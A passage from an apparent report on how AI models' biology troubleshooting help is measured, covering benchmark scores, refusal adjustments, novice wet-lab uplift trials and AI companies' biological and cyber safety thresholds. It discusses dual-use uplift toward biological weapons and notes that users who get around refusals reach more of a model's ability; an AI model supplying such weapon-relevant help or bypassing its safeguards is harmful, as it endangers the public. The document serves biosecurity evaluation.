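SecureBio also noticed a few questions where the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. If those answers are correct, the models' scores are slightly too low. This problem will grow as models improve, because a test marked against expert opinion gives no credit for a better answer that differs from the experts'.

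### Planted errors and real changes

Other tests deliberately add errors to a written procedure. In BioLP-bench, which Ivan Ivanov published in 2024, models must find the mistake that would ruin an experiment and ignore harmless changes. In a bread recipe, leaving out the yeast would be such a mistake, while changing the colour of the bowl would be harmless. Without the harmless changes, a model that flagged everything as a mistake would look skilled.

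BioLP-bench is closer to proofreading than to troubleshooting, since nothing has failed yet and the model has no symptoms to work from. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models that anyone can download and run scored between 12.5% and 25.0% on the benchmark. All four came out in 2025, so newer models have probably overtaken them. The scores still matter for misuse because no company oversees how people use models they run themselves.

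ProtocolQA is part of FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, a broad set of biology research tasks from 2024. Each question uses a well-known published protocol with a glaring error added, describes the symptoms seen at the bench and asks how to fix the procedure. The original questions were multiple choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so that the model has to come up with the answer itself, as it would with a real user.

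A model may have learned the answers to a public test during training, a problem called contamination. FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench and kept the rest private to check for this.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that aren't online. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to substantially change at least several steps. They wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in total. Each question describes a failed result, and the model has to find the error that caused it. The error may be in how someone carried out a step, such as mixing a sample badly. This makes the test more relevant to beginners, who can follow every written step and still fail.

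An older set, which OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published, has 60 multiple-choice questions about all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some cover details that a person could otherwise get only by knowing people in the field or contacting a paper's authors. Others cover things that only people who have tried the procedure know. All of this is weak tacit knowledge, since a written test can't measure the somatic kind.

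In a planted-error test, the question writer knows the cause of the failure because they invented it, but real failures may have different causes. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), from the laboratory software company Benchling, tries to avoid this problem. According to *K-Bench* (2026), the BenchBench tasks come from changes that scientists made to published protocols. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's co-founder, Singhal, gives the example of cells that die after a gene-editing step, a problem that a textbook explanation of gene editing won't help anyone fix. Using real changes makes the tasks more realistic but the answers less certain, because a scientist may have changed a step out of habit or to save money, and another change might have worked just as well.

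LabWorkBench, another OpenAI test, asks models to connect a change in a real protocol with its effect on the result. Its data are private. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model that OpenAI trained for biology research, scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for the general model it was based on. OpenAI gives no human score, so the results don't show whether either model is as good as a scientist. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists LabWorkBench among the measures of benefit and TroubleshootingBench, a few pages later, among the measures of danger, although the two tests measure very similar skills.

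### Scores in 2026

OpenAI published results for four of these tests when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For three of them, it compared the results with the score of the expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than about four-fifths of the experts tested. For the fourth, the Gryphon set, it compared them with the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is treated as the group's answer.

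| Test | Expert comparison | Astra's score | Correct among questions it answered | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | about 60% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 54% | 41.4% | about 43% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon set | 80% | 63.3% | about 86% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | about 57% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reported all these figures except the share of answered questions that were correct, which can be calculated from the two scores immediately before and after it.

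Astra does well on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench but stays below the experts on ProtocolQA, even though ProtocolQA has glaring errors in famous protocols and TroubleshootingBench has subtle errors in protocols the model has never seen. Most of the difference comes from the experts. The expert comparison drops from 54% on ProtocolQA to 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, while Astra's scores on the two tests are only seven points apart. A scientist will know many of the famous protocols but only a few of other laboratories' private procedures, so models have an advantage when the questions go beyond any one person's experience.

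The human figures are also uncertain because so few people took part. The human baseline came from nineteen scientists for ProtocolQA and twelve for TroubleshootingBench. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, so one more good troubleshooter among them could have moved it by several points. FutureHouse similarly warned that its human comparison for LAB-Bench might be "unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists".

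SecureBio's separate tests gave similar results. It measured Astra at 57.8% on the virology test, its highest score so far, and at 57.7% on a second version. SecureBio had also tested OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the summer of 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol scored higher than every human expert on each of its four knowledge tests. One of these, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting for microbes that biosecurity experts chose because they might be used as weapons. Astra and Sol both scored about 66% on it, so the models' ability isn't limited to the less hazardous methods in the original virology test.

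The newest scores have barely changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on the virology test in July, and Astra scored 55.8% in September. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI found that Sol did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, although the best models get only about half of it right. Some questions may have several reasonable answers and a key that accepts only one, which would limit scores even if models became better troubleshooters. Or models may have stopped improving at this kind of diagnosis. New experts could test which explanation is right by marking the models' "wrong" answers without seeing the key.

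Tests with the same name can have different questions. OpenAI's version of the virology test had 350 questions in July and 322 in September. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a version with 279. A difference of one or two points between models from different companies therefore means very little, although such differences are too small to explain the gap between models and experts.

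### What a refused question is worth

Companies train their models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Refusals affect the Gryphon set most. Astra's score there is equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, or 54 if every refusal counts as correct, so the model refused about 16 questions. OpenAI reports the higher figure as a cautious upper limit because it would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss one.

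SecureBio leaves out refused questions and calculates the score from the rest. For the Gryphon set, this gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%, which is still above the expert comparison. The method works well when a model refuses only a few questions. But SecureBio found that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of questions in two of its tests. If a model answers only a tenth of a test, and probably the least alarming tenth, its score can't be compared with the score of someone who answered every question.

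The most useful figure depends on who is asking for help. The raw score includes refusals, so it measures the help available to someone using the ordinary product. A user who gets around the refusals comes closer to the model's full ability, which lies somewhere between the raw score and OpenAI's upper limit.

Refusals also make progress hard to interpret. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, so its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes the rise mostly to safety training and less to better biology skills.

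### Photographs and attached files

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that an assistant could look at a dish and judge whether the cells were healthy. The virology test provides some evidence on this, because 221 of its 322 questions include a picture. Astra scored 55.8%, or about 180 correct answers. Even if it answered all 101 text-only questions correctly, it must have answered at least 79 of the image questions correctly. That is about 36%, which is above the experts' average for the whole test.

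The model may have answered correctly without understanding the pictures, because a written description can give away the answer, for example by mentioning that the cells have come loose from the dish. To check, researchers could give a model the same questions with and without the images and compare its scores. Beam's developers avoided the issue by using only the text questions, on which they put the experts' score at 21.1%. Experts scored nearly the same on the full test, at 22.1%, so the pictures don't seem to be what makes the questions difficult for people.

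An image question tests whether a model can interpret a picture taken by an expert who knew what to photograph, when, and at what magnification. A beginner may send a blurred picture of the wrong flask. Test writers also make sure that each question contains enough information to answer it, but some photographs, like the pupil's picture of cloudy broth, don't show enough to identify the problem, however well the model interprets them.

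*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, uses less tidy problems. It has 750 tasks that 173 scientists wrote about their own kind of work in drug research and biology. More than half come with at least one file, such as a microscope image, a picture of a gel, a table of data or raw instrument output, and the model has to find the relevant part before interpreting it. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 25 points to check, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the marks.

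The best model, a version of GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks in LifeSciBench. OpenAI reports 25.7% for the general model GPT-5.5. Both rates are well below OpenAI's scores on the virology test. Messy files are probably one reason, but they can't be the only one, because nearly half of the tasks have no file and the pass mark is strict. GPT-Rosalind earned about 58% of the marks on average, so many of its failed answers must have been partly right. Troubleshooting is only part of one of the seven kinds of work in LifeSciBench, so the results are better evidence of how models handle real research material in general than of how well they diagnose failures from pictures.

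The grading also adds some doubt. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told R&D World that GPT-5.5 grades the answers against the experts' schemes. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models under test, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Detailed schemes limit this effect, because checking for a particular number leaves less room for leniency.

### From a test question to a failed experiment

In all of these tests, someone who understands the subject has already done part of the troubleshooting by recognizing that something is wrong and describing it in the right terms. A beginner may be unable to do either, so test scores overstate the help that beginners get, though this matters much less for experts.

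SecureBio accepts "to some degree" the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a person far enough to get stuck on the kinds of problems the test covers. This is plausible for someone who has used the model since the start of a project, because its earlier answers will have taught them the terminology. The reply is weaker when a failure has no obvious signs, because the user then has no reason to ask.

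Test questions also supply the relevant evidence, which is another reason scores overstate how well models can diagnose real failures. If a question mentions an incubator's temperature, a sensible reader suspects that the temperature matters. In a real laboratory, nobody has filtered the facts, and the important one may be missing. BioLP-bench reduces the problem a little by including harmless changes that models have to rule out, and LifeSciBench deliberately leaves some of its context vague. The problem is worst in multiple-choice questions, which list the correct diagnosis among the options.

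Most of the tests allow only one answer, which usually makes them understate what a model can do. The model must diagnose the problem from the first description, without asking the pupil what the flask smells like or suggesting a second flask without yeast. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation would be closer to real use, but say they kept to a single answer to isolate how well a model handles one self-contained problem. But extra rounds don't always help, as the repeated errors in *Operon-S1* showed.

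Strict scoring also understates how much a model can help, because a scientist who wants to rescue an experiment needs only one fix that works. On the virology test, a model could identify that fix but get no credit because it made a mistake about a side issue. OpenAI also describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or extra tools might reveal abilities that its tests missed.

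Finally, nobody in these tests has to carry out the fix. "Prepare a fresh batch under sterile conditions" may earn full marks, but it won't help a beginner who contaminated the first batch through clumsy handling and will do the same again. A wrong answer in a test also has no consequences, whereas acting on one in the lab can use up the last of the material.

An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose a model with all the evidence finds the right fix 48% of the time, as Astra did on TroubleshootingBench. Suppose also that a beginner leaves out the decisive detail half the time, in which case the model never finds the fix, and carries out a correct fix successfully 70% of the time. One round of help then solves the problem with probability 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 17%. Three independent rounds raise the chance to about 42%. The test score would therefore overstate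 the model's helpfulness almost threefold for a beginner with one attempt, and understate it for a beginner with many.

A model with high test scores can also have poor judgement. SecureBio's own scientists questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks. The model had outscored every expert on SecureBio's written tests, but the scientists still concluded that people had to stay involved because of its "limitations in judgement and perspective". Identifying true statements about an existing experiment appears to be easier than deciding what to do next in an ongoing project.

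*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, sets its tasks in more realistic situations and aims to measure whether an AI system can do useful scientific work in addition to recalling facts. Edison Scientific, the company that developed it, says it still had to compromise on which tasks to include and suggests running future tests in a physical wet lab.

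## Whether troubleshooting help changes what people achieve in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The AI group was no more likely to complete the main set of tasks, which surprised many experts. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and a later study of participants' notebooks suggests that both bad advice and a lack of manual skill held the AI group back.

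### How the Active Site trial worked

In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other 76 participants could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results.

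Participants worked on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (known as cloning) and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Together, these three tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

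Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make unlimited attempts and read online forums, but they couldn't post on the forums or get help from other people. These rules resemble the situation of someone hiding a project, who can't ask for help openly. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could do than what an ordinary account would allow.

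### What the beginners achieved

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without (p = 0.759), so this result gives no sign that AI helped people finish. Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of all three tasks as their main measure before the trial began, because anyone who fails at one core task would also fail to build a virus.

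The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the biggest gap in cell culture. The p-value for that gap was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would roughly double the p-value. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, whereas OpenAI corrected heavily in its 2024 study of written answers.

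Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and the p-value fell to 0.025. This comparison better reflects what persistent people can do, but it could be misleading if having AI affected who dropped out.

AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the other group.

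The internet-only group's results also matter for the debate about tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives judging whether cells are healthy as an example of a skill that people can't put into words. Yet more than half of these beginners, without a mentor or a model, learned enough of it from web pages and videos to keep human cells healthy through three rounds of growth.

### Why the trial could have missed a benefit

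Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters also overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it.

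Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more AI users had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would be 73%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

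Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. The researchers added this analysis after few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a test chosen in advance.

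People with AI were an estimated 1.3 times as likely to complete the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI made each of three core tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and those gains multiplied as they did in the illustrative model of repeated attempts, the figure would be about 2.7. One likely reason the estimate was lower is that everyone had to get through cloning, where AI didn't seem to help.

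Counting only finished tasks also misses people who got most of the way. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, such as starting work, requesting materials and getting a first partial result. For 21 of the 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones, so an early lead can carry through to later steps. An analysis based on the furthest step each person reached still favoured AI on all four tasks, with probabilities of a benefit between 81% and 96%.

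Some of the AI group's lead probably came from instructions rather than from troubleshooting. The AI group requested its first cloning materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. In cell culture, where AI seemed to help most, the transcripts show that people readily got step-by-step instructions. Because the AI group had the models from the first day, the results can't show how much of its progress came from better first attempts and how much from better recovery after failures.

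### Photographs, messages and YouTube

According to usage records, AI users sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% uploaded images for a model to analyse. The true share may be higher because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude.

People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, where 1 means no relationship; interval 0.59 to 1.52). People who exchanged more text with the models didn't do clearly better either.

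Sending photographs could have a real benefit that this comparison doesn't show. People weren't randomly assigned to upload many images, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to photograph them than someone whose cells are thriving. The number of images also doesn't indicate whether they showed the problem.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, suggests in an essay for METR, which evaluates AI models, that the 40% of AI users with no recorded image uploads may have missed a feature that could help with failed experiments. He says it will take more data to find out.

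Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think a demonstration may convey things like sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text. A video can't respond to a failed experiment, so YouTube's popularity suggests that beginners often needed to see a step done properly more than they needed a diagnosis. But the survey compared YouTube with each AI model separately, so support for AI may have been split between several products.

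Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably came more from the models than from the difficulty of the work.

### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Cloning was the only task in which the AI group did worse, with 12 successes against 14 in the other group. Participants had to choose the right starting materials from a set and a suitable method for joining them before starting bench work. They could make both choices entirely on a computer, so one might have expected a model to do well on this part.

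The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 then succeeded, and the natural explanation at first was that the other 44 lacked the manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in November 2026 after studying the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 people had requested several sets of materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The team therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven used a combination of materials that couldn't work, and four more had the right materials but used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded.

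On these figures, the success rate for the bench work rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). Much of the failure would then be due to the advice people received rather than their technique, because 31 people were attempting something that would have failed however skilfully they did it.

The 41% success rate among the 29 people with a workable plan is an upper estimate. Nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right materials and method, but if the 29 were more careful or better informed, a larger share of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench work. The rate also counts success at any point in the eight weeks, so the chance of success on a single attempt was lower. Manual skill may still have been a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 failed.

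People who doubt that advice can make up for what beginners lack cite the trial's main result, in which AI brought no clear gain. The notebooks weaken that evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even flawless advice would do little for most beginners, but many people in this task never received flawless advice. The reanalysis does little to weaken her argument on the other hands-on tasks.

Participants had a chance to discover their mistake by sending the DNA they had made for analysis. The result came back within a day and was the closest thing in the trial to an error message. Yet 31 people were still using the wrong materials or method in their last attempt. Some may have had nothing to send, and others may never have shown a model the result, but a good troubleshooter would still have asked what they had put in the tube.

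These figures cover only the AI group. By the original count, the internet-only group requested the correct materials at a similar rate, so its members may have made as many mistakes in the lab. The reanalysis is therefore evidence that the models didn't give people an advantage, but it doesn't show that they left people worse off. SecureBio had a stake in the question because it had argued a month earlier that people overestimate the barrier from tacit knowledge, but the count of who used which materials doesn't depend on that argument.

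Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This is the most favourable case, and it assumes that people would have followed the better advice. Nobody has yet published a trial in which beginners use a 2026 model's advice in the laboratory.

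### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller, but participants were allowed only two attempts, which makes it easier to see who recovered from a failure. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make common laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The procedure took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's.

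| Result | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Failed at first, then finished on the second attempt | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Made the protein, according to a laboratory test | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group's lead came entirely from the first attempt. Among people who failed and tried again, half succeeded in each group, so there is no sign that ChatGPT helped them recover, though far too few people tried again to rule it out. The lead on the first attempt is also weak evidence that ChatGPT helped, since the AI group would do at least that well about a quarter of the time if ChatGPT made no difference.

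When someone in either group could not continue, an expert also gave them brief guidance on how to proceed with a second attempt. This was reasonable in a pilot, because it let the team watch people attempt more of the procedure. But it meant that both groups had a human troubleshooter at the point where the model's help should have mattered most.

One person in each group passed every daily check and still had no detectable protein at the end. Neither had reason to ask for help, because the failure appeared only in the final test. A model that responds only to problems the user reports can't do much about a failure like this.

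### Long sessions at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in work that people could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others, in alternation. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the coding and design tasks, each with either AI or only the internet. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could compare answers from several mid-2025 models.

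Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without AI to about 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test without AI and 27.7% with it, above the expert virologists' average of about 22%.

Long exchanges with AI seem to have been worthwhile, since on most of the tests people with AI improved as they worked, while people without it hardly improved. Answers written with AI were also 37 percentage points more likely to include the correction of a major error. Zhang and colleagues think such corrections may explain more of the gain than the models' explanations do. The finding is tentative because an AI model did the classifying and the interval around the 37-point estimate runs from 6 to 67 points.

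Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. If the researchers are right that it is important, people may not recognise what helps them most. That is a reason to be cautious about the votes for YouTube in Active Site's trial.

People did no better with AI on a long virology design exercise, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed much of what AI could have added. If so, some of the uplift on other tests may have come from AI helping people find the right information. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the exercise is weak evidence on its own.

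Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices evidently missed much of the help available, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. They were also overconfident. When they felt completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A beginner who is equally overconfident in the laboratory may stop looking for the cause of a failure too early.

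Different starting rates partly explain the contrast with Active Site's results. More than half of the beginners in that trial succeeded at cell culture without AI, so even perfect help could have raised the rate only 1.8-fold, whereas a test score of 5% can easily triple. That limit can't explain the small gains on the harder laboratory tasks, where there was plenty of room to improve. People in the laboratory also had to notice their own failures and carry out the fixes.

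### Whether trained people gain more

Trained biologists should get more out of a troubleshooter than beginners, because they are more likely to notice a failure early, describe it accurately, reject a bad suggestion and carry out a good one. Hong and colleagues offer this as one reason models that score well on tests might still give beginners little help. But trained people also need less help, since they can solve many problems themselves or ask a colleague.

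Most of the evidence comes from written plans. In OpenAI's early 2024 study, experts gained more than students, though the experts also had a version of GPT-4 that refused less often. In a later Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The gain was large, but the participants did not have to make their plans work.

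No controlled trial of AI help for trained biologists at the bench appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between prior experience and how much AI helped with cell culture, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner, so the result can't settle whether AI helps trained biologists.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure the gain. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10% for novices and from 60% to 75% for trained people. The novices' rate doubles while the trained people's rises by only a quarter, but AI adds five successes per hundred novices and fifteen per hundred trained people. The number of added successes is more useful for estimating danger, but it has to be combined with the number of people in each group who would try to cause harm.

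Trained people are harder to study than novices. Righetti points out that expert teams are harder to recruit. Standard tasks may also be too easy for them to show much improvement. Researchers then need harder or more original tasks, where success is more difficult to define. Work on potentially dangerous subjects also needs closer oversight.

Experts also differ widely in skill, since a virologist with ten years' experience of one technique may never have tried another. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that randomly assigning about 100 experts would probably deal with this. Random assignment would make the comparison fair on average, but these differences could still hide a modest effect. The commenter also suggested recruiting people at a similar career stage, which would help by narrowing the differences.

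Measuring speed is another way to study people who would succeed anyway. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, did this for software research. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups had AI, this is the gain from a better model, not the total uplift. A similar trial in biology would take longer, because better advice doesn't make cells grow faster, but it could show whether trained people waste fewer weeks on failed experiments.

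Active Site has said that its method could extend to PhD students. Its 2025 trial remains the largest public one, and no newer wet-lab trial seems to have taken its place. Righetti reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new leading models came out while it was running, so the results of even a well-run trial are likely to apply to models that many users have already replaced.

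### A trial that would isolate troubleshooting

Active Site compared people who could use AI for everything with people who couldn't use it at all. A trial of troubleshooting alone would give both groups the same tested protocol, the right materials and the same videos, but only one group interactive help. Nobody could then fail because a model had chosen the wrong materials at the start, or succeed because it had found better instructions.

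If one group had the model from the beginning, the model's advice might prevent some failures, so the people who did fail would no longer be comparable between the groups. It would be better to withhold the model from each person until their first failure, then randomly assign them either to get it or to continue with the protocol and the internet. The two groups should then be similar when troubleshooting begins.

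Researchers could plant harmless faults rather than wait for people to fail by accident. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos suggest mislabelled samples, for example. Some faults should be obvious and others hard to see, because noticing a failure is part of troubleshooting. The Los Alamos team also recommends dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which would let each person face several faults.

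The main measure would be the share of people who repaired a fault within a fixed number of further attempts. If 30% repaired it without AI and 50% with it, a trial with a little over 90 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is not many more people than Active Site recruited. Detecting a smaller effect would require a much larger trial.

A third group could get a troubleshooting guide that the same model wrote in advance, covering common failures and their remedies. If this group did as well as the interactive group, the information would seem to matter more than the exchange. If the interactive group did much better, the exchange would be adding something the guide could not. A fourth group could get help by text from a human expert, which would show how close the model came to replacing a remote mentor.

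For each fault, observers should record whether the person noticed it, whether they reported the important detail, whether the diagnosis was right and whether they carried out the fix properly. If people kept failing after correct diagnoses, manual skill would be the likely obstacle. If the diagnoses were wrong, observers could check whether the model had made a mistake or the user had left something out. Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this from notebooks and transcripts more than a year after the Active Site trial ended.

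At the end, the researchers could take the model away and give everyone a new example of a fault they had already seen. If the people who had used AI could fix it more often than the others, they would have learned something from the help. If they did no better, they had probably relied on the model each time.

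## What the classification changes for safety thresholds, refusals and access

Before anyone has run a trial like that, AI companies have to decide how much troubleshooting help to allow. Whether they classify this help as giving information or doing the work makes little difference to whether a model counts as dangerous in biology, because they define that mostly by what people could achieve with the model. The classification matters much more for which safeguards can work. Filtering dangerous facts suits a model that gives information, and limiting tools suits a model that acts, but neither does much about a model that helps someone correct their own mistakes.

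### Whether advice alone could cross a company's threshold

Leading AI companies publish thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which they plan stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the foundation of its approach. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April.

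AI Lab Watch's critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks and paraphrases the biological one.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Could troubleshooting advice alone reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Enable novices to create biological or chemical threats | Yes, if failed experiments are what stops them |
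| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Probably not |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Yes, in principle |
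| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating them | Debatable |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Attack many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No |
| Google, cyber | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | Yes, in principle |

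The thresholds for known biological weapons depend on how much a model's help changes the outcome. In the illustrative model, correct diagnoses raised the chance of finishing from 19% to 62%. If a real AI model helped a beginner that much with a weapons project, it would be hard to argue that the help wasn't significant. Active Site's trial found no clear gain of this kind, but it used harmless tasks and models from 2025.

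It is unclear how large the effect must be for a model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for biology. AI Lab Watch complains that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic training, that could mean a hundred people or the whole million. A company could therefore measure troubleshooting uplift perfectly and still not know whether its model had reached High.

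In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace rare expert talent. The threshold for novel weapons is harder to reach through troubleshooting because it covers the whole path from designing an agent to releasing it. To meet it, the model would have to let a team do what otherwise takes one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Diagnosing failed experiments is part of such a specialist's job, but a model that only diagnoses still leaves the design to somebody else.

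The result also depends on what the company compares the model with. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold assumes access to nothing better than the best models of 2023. If companies instead compared each model with last year's, every release might add too little uplift to reach the threshold. Google considers other companies' models later, when deciding whether to release its own. If equally capable models with weaker protections are already public, it may conclude that releasing its model adds little risk.

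The classification matters more in cyber. AI Lab Watch reads OpenAI's High threshold as requiring automation and worries that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The words "including by" in the threshold allow a broader reading, in which debugging advice could count if it removed a bottleneck for enough attackers. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company applies cyber safeguards to its models.

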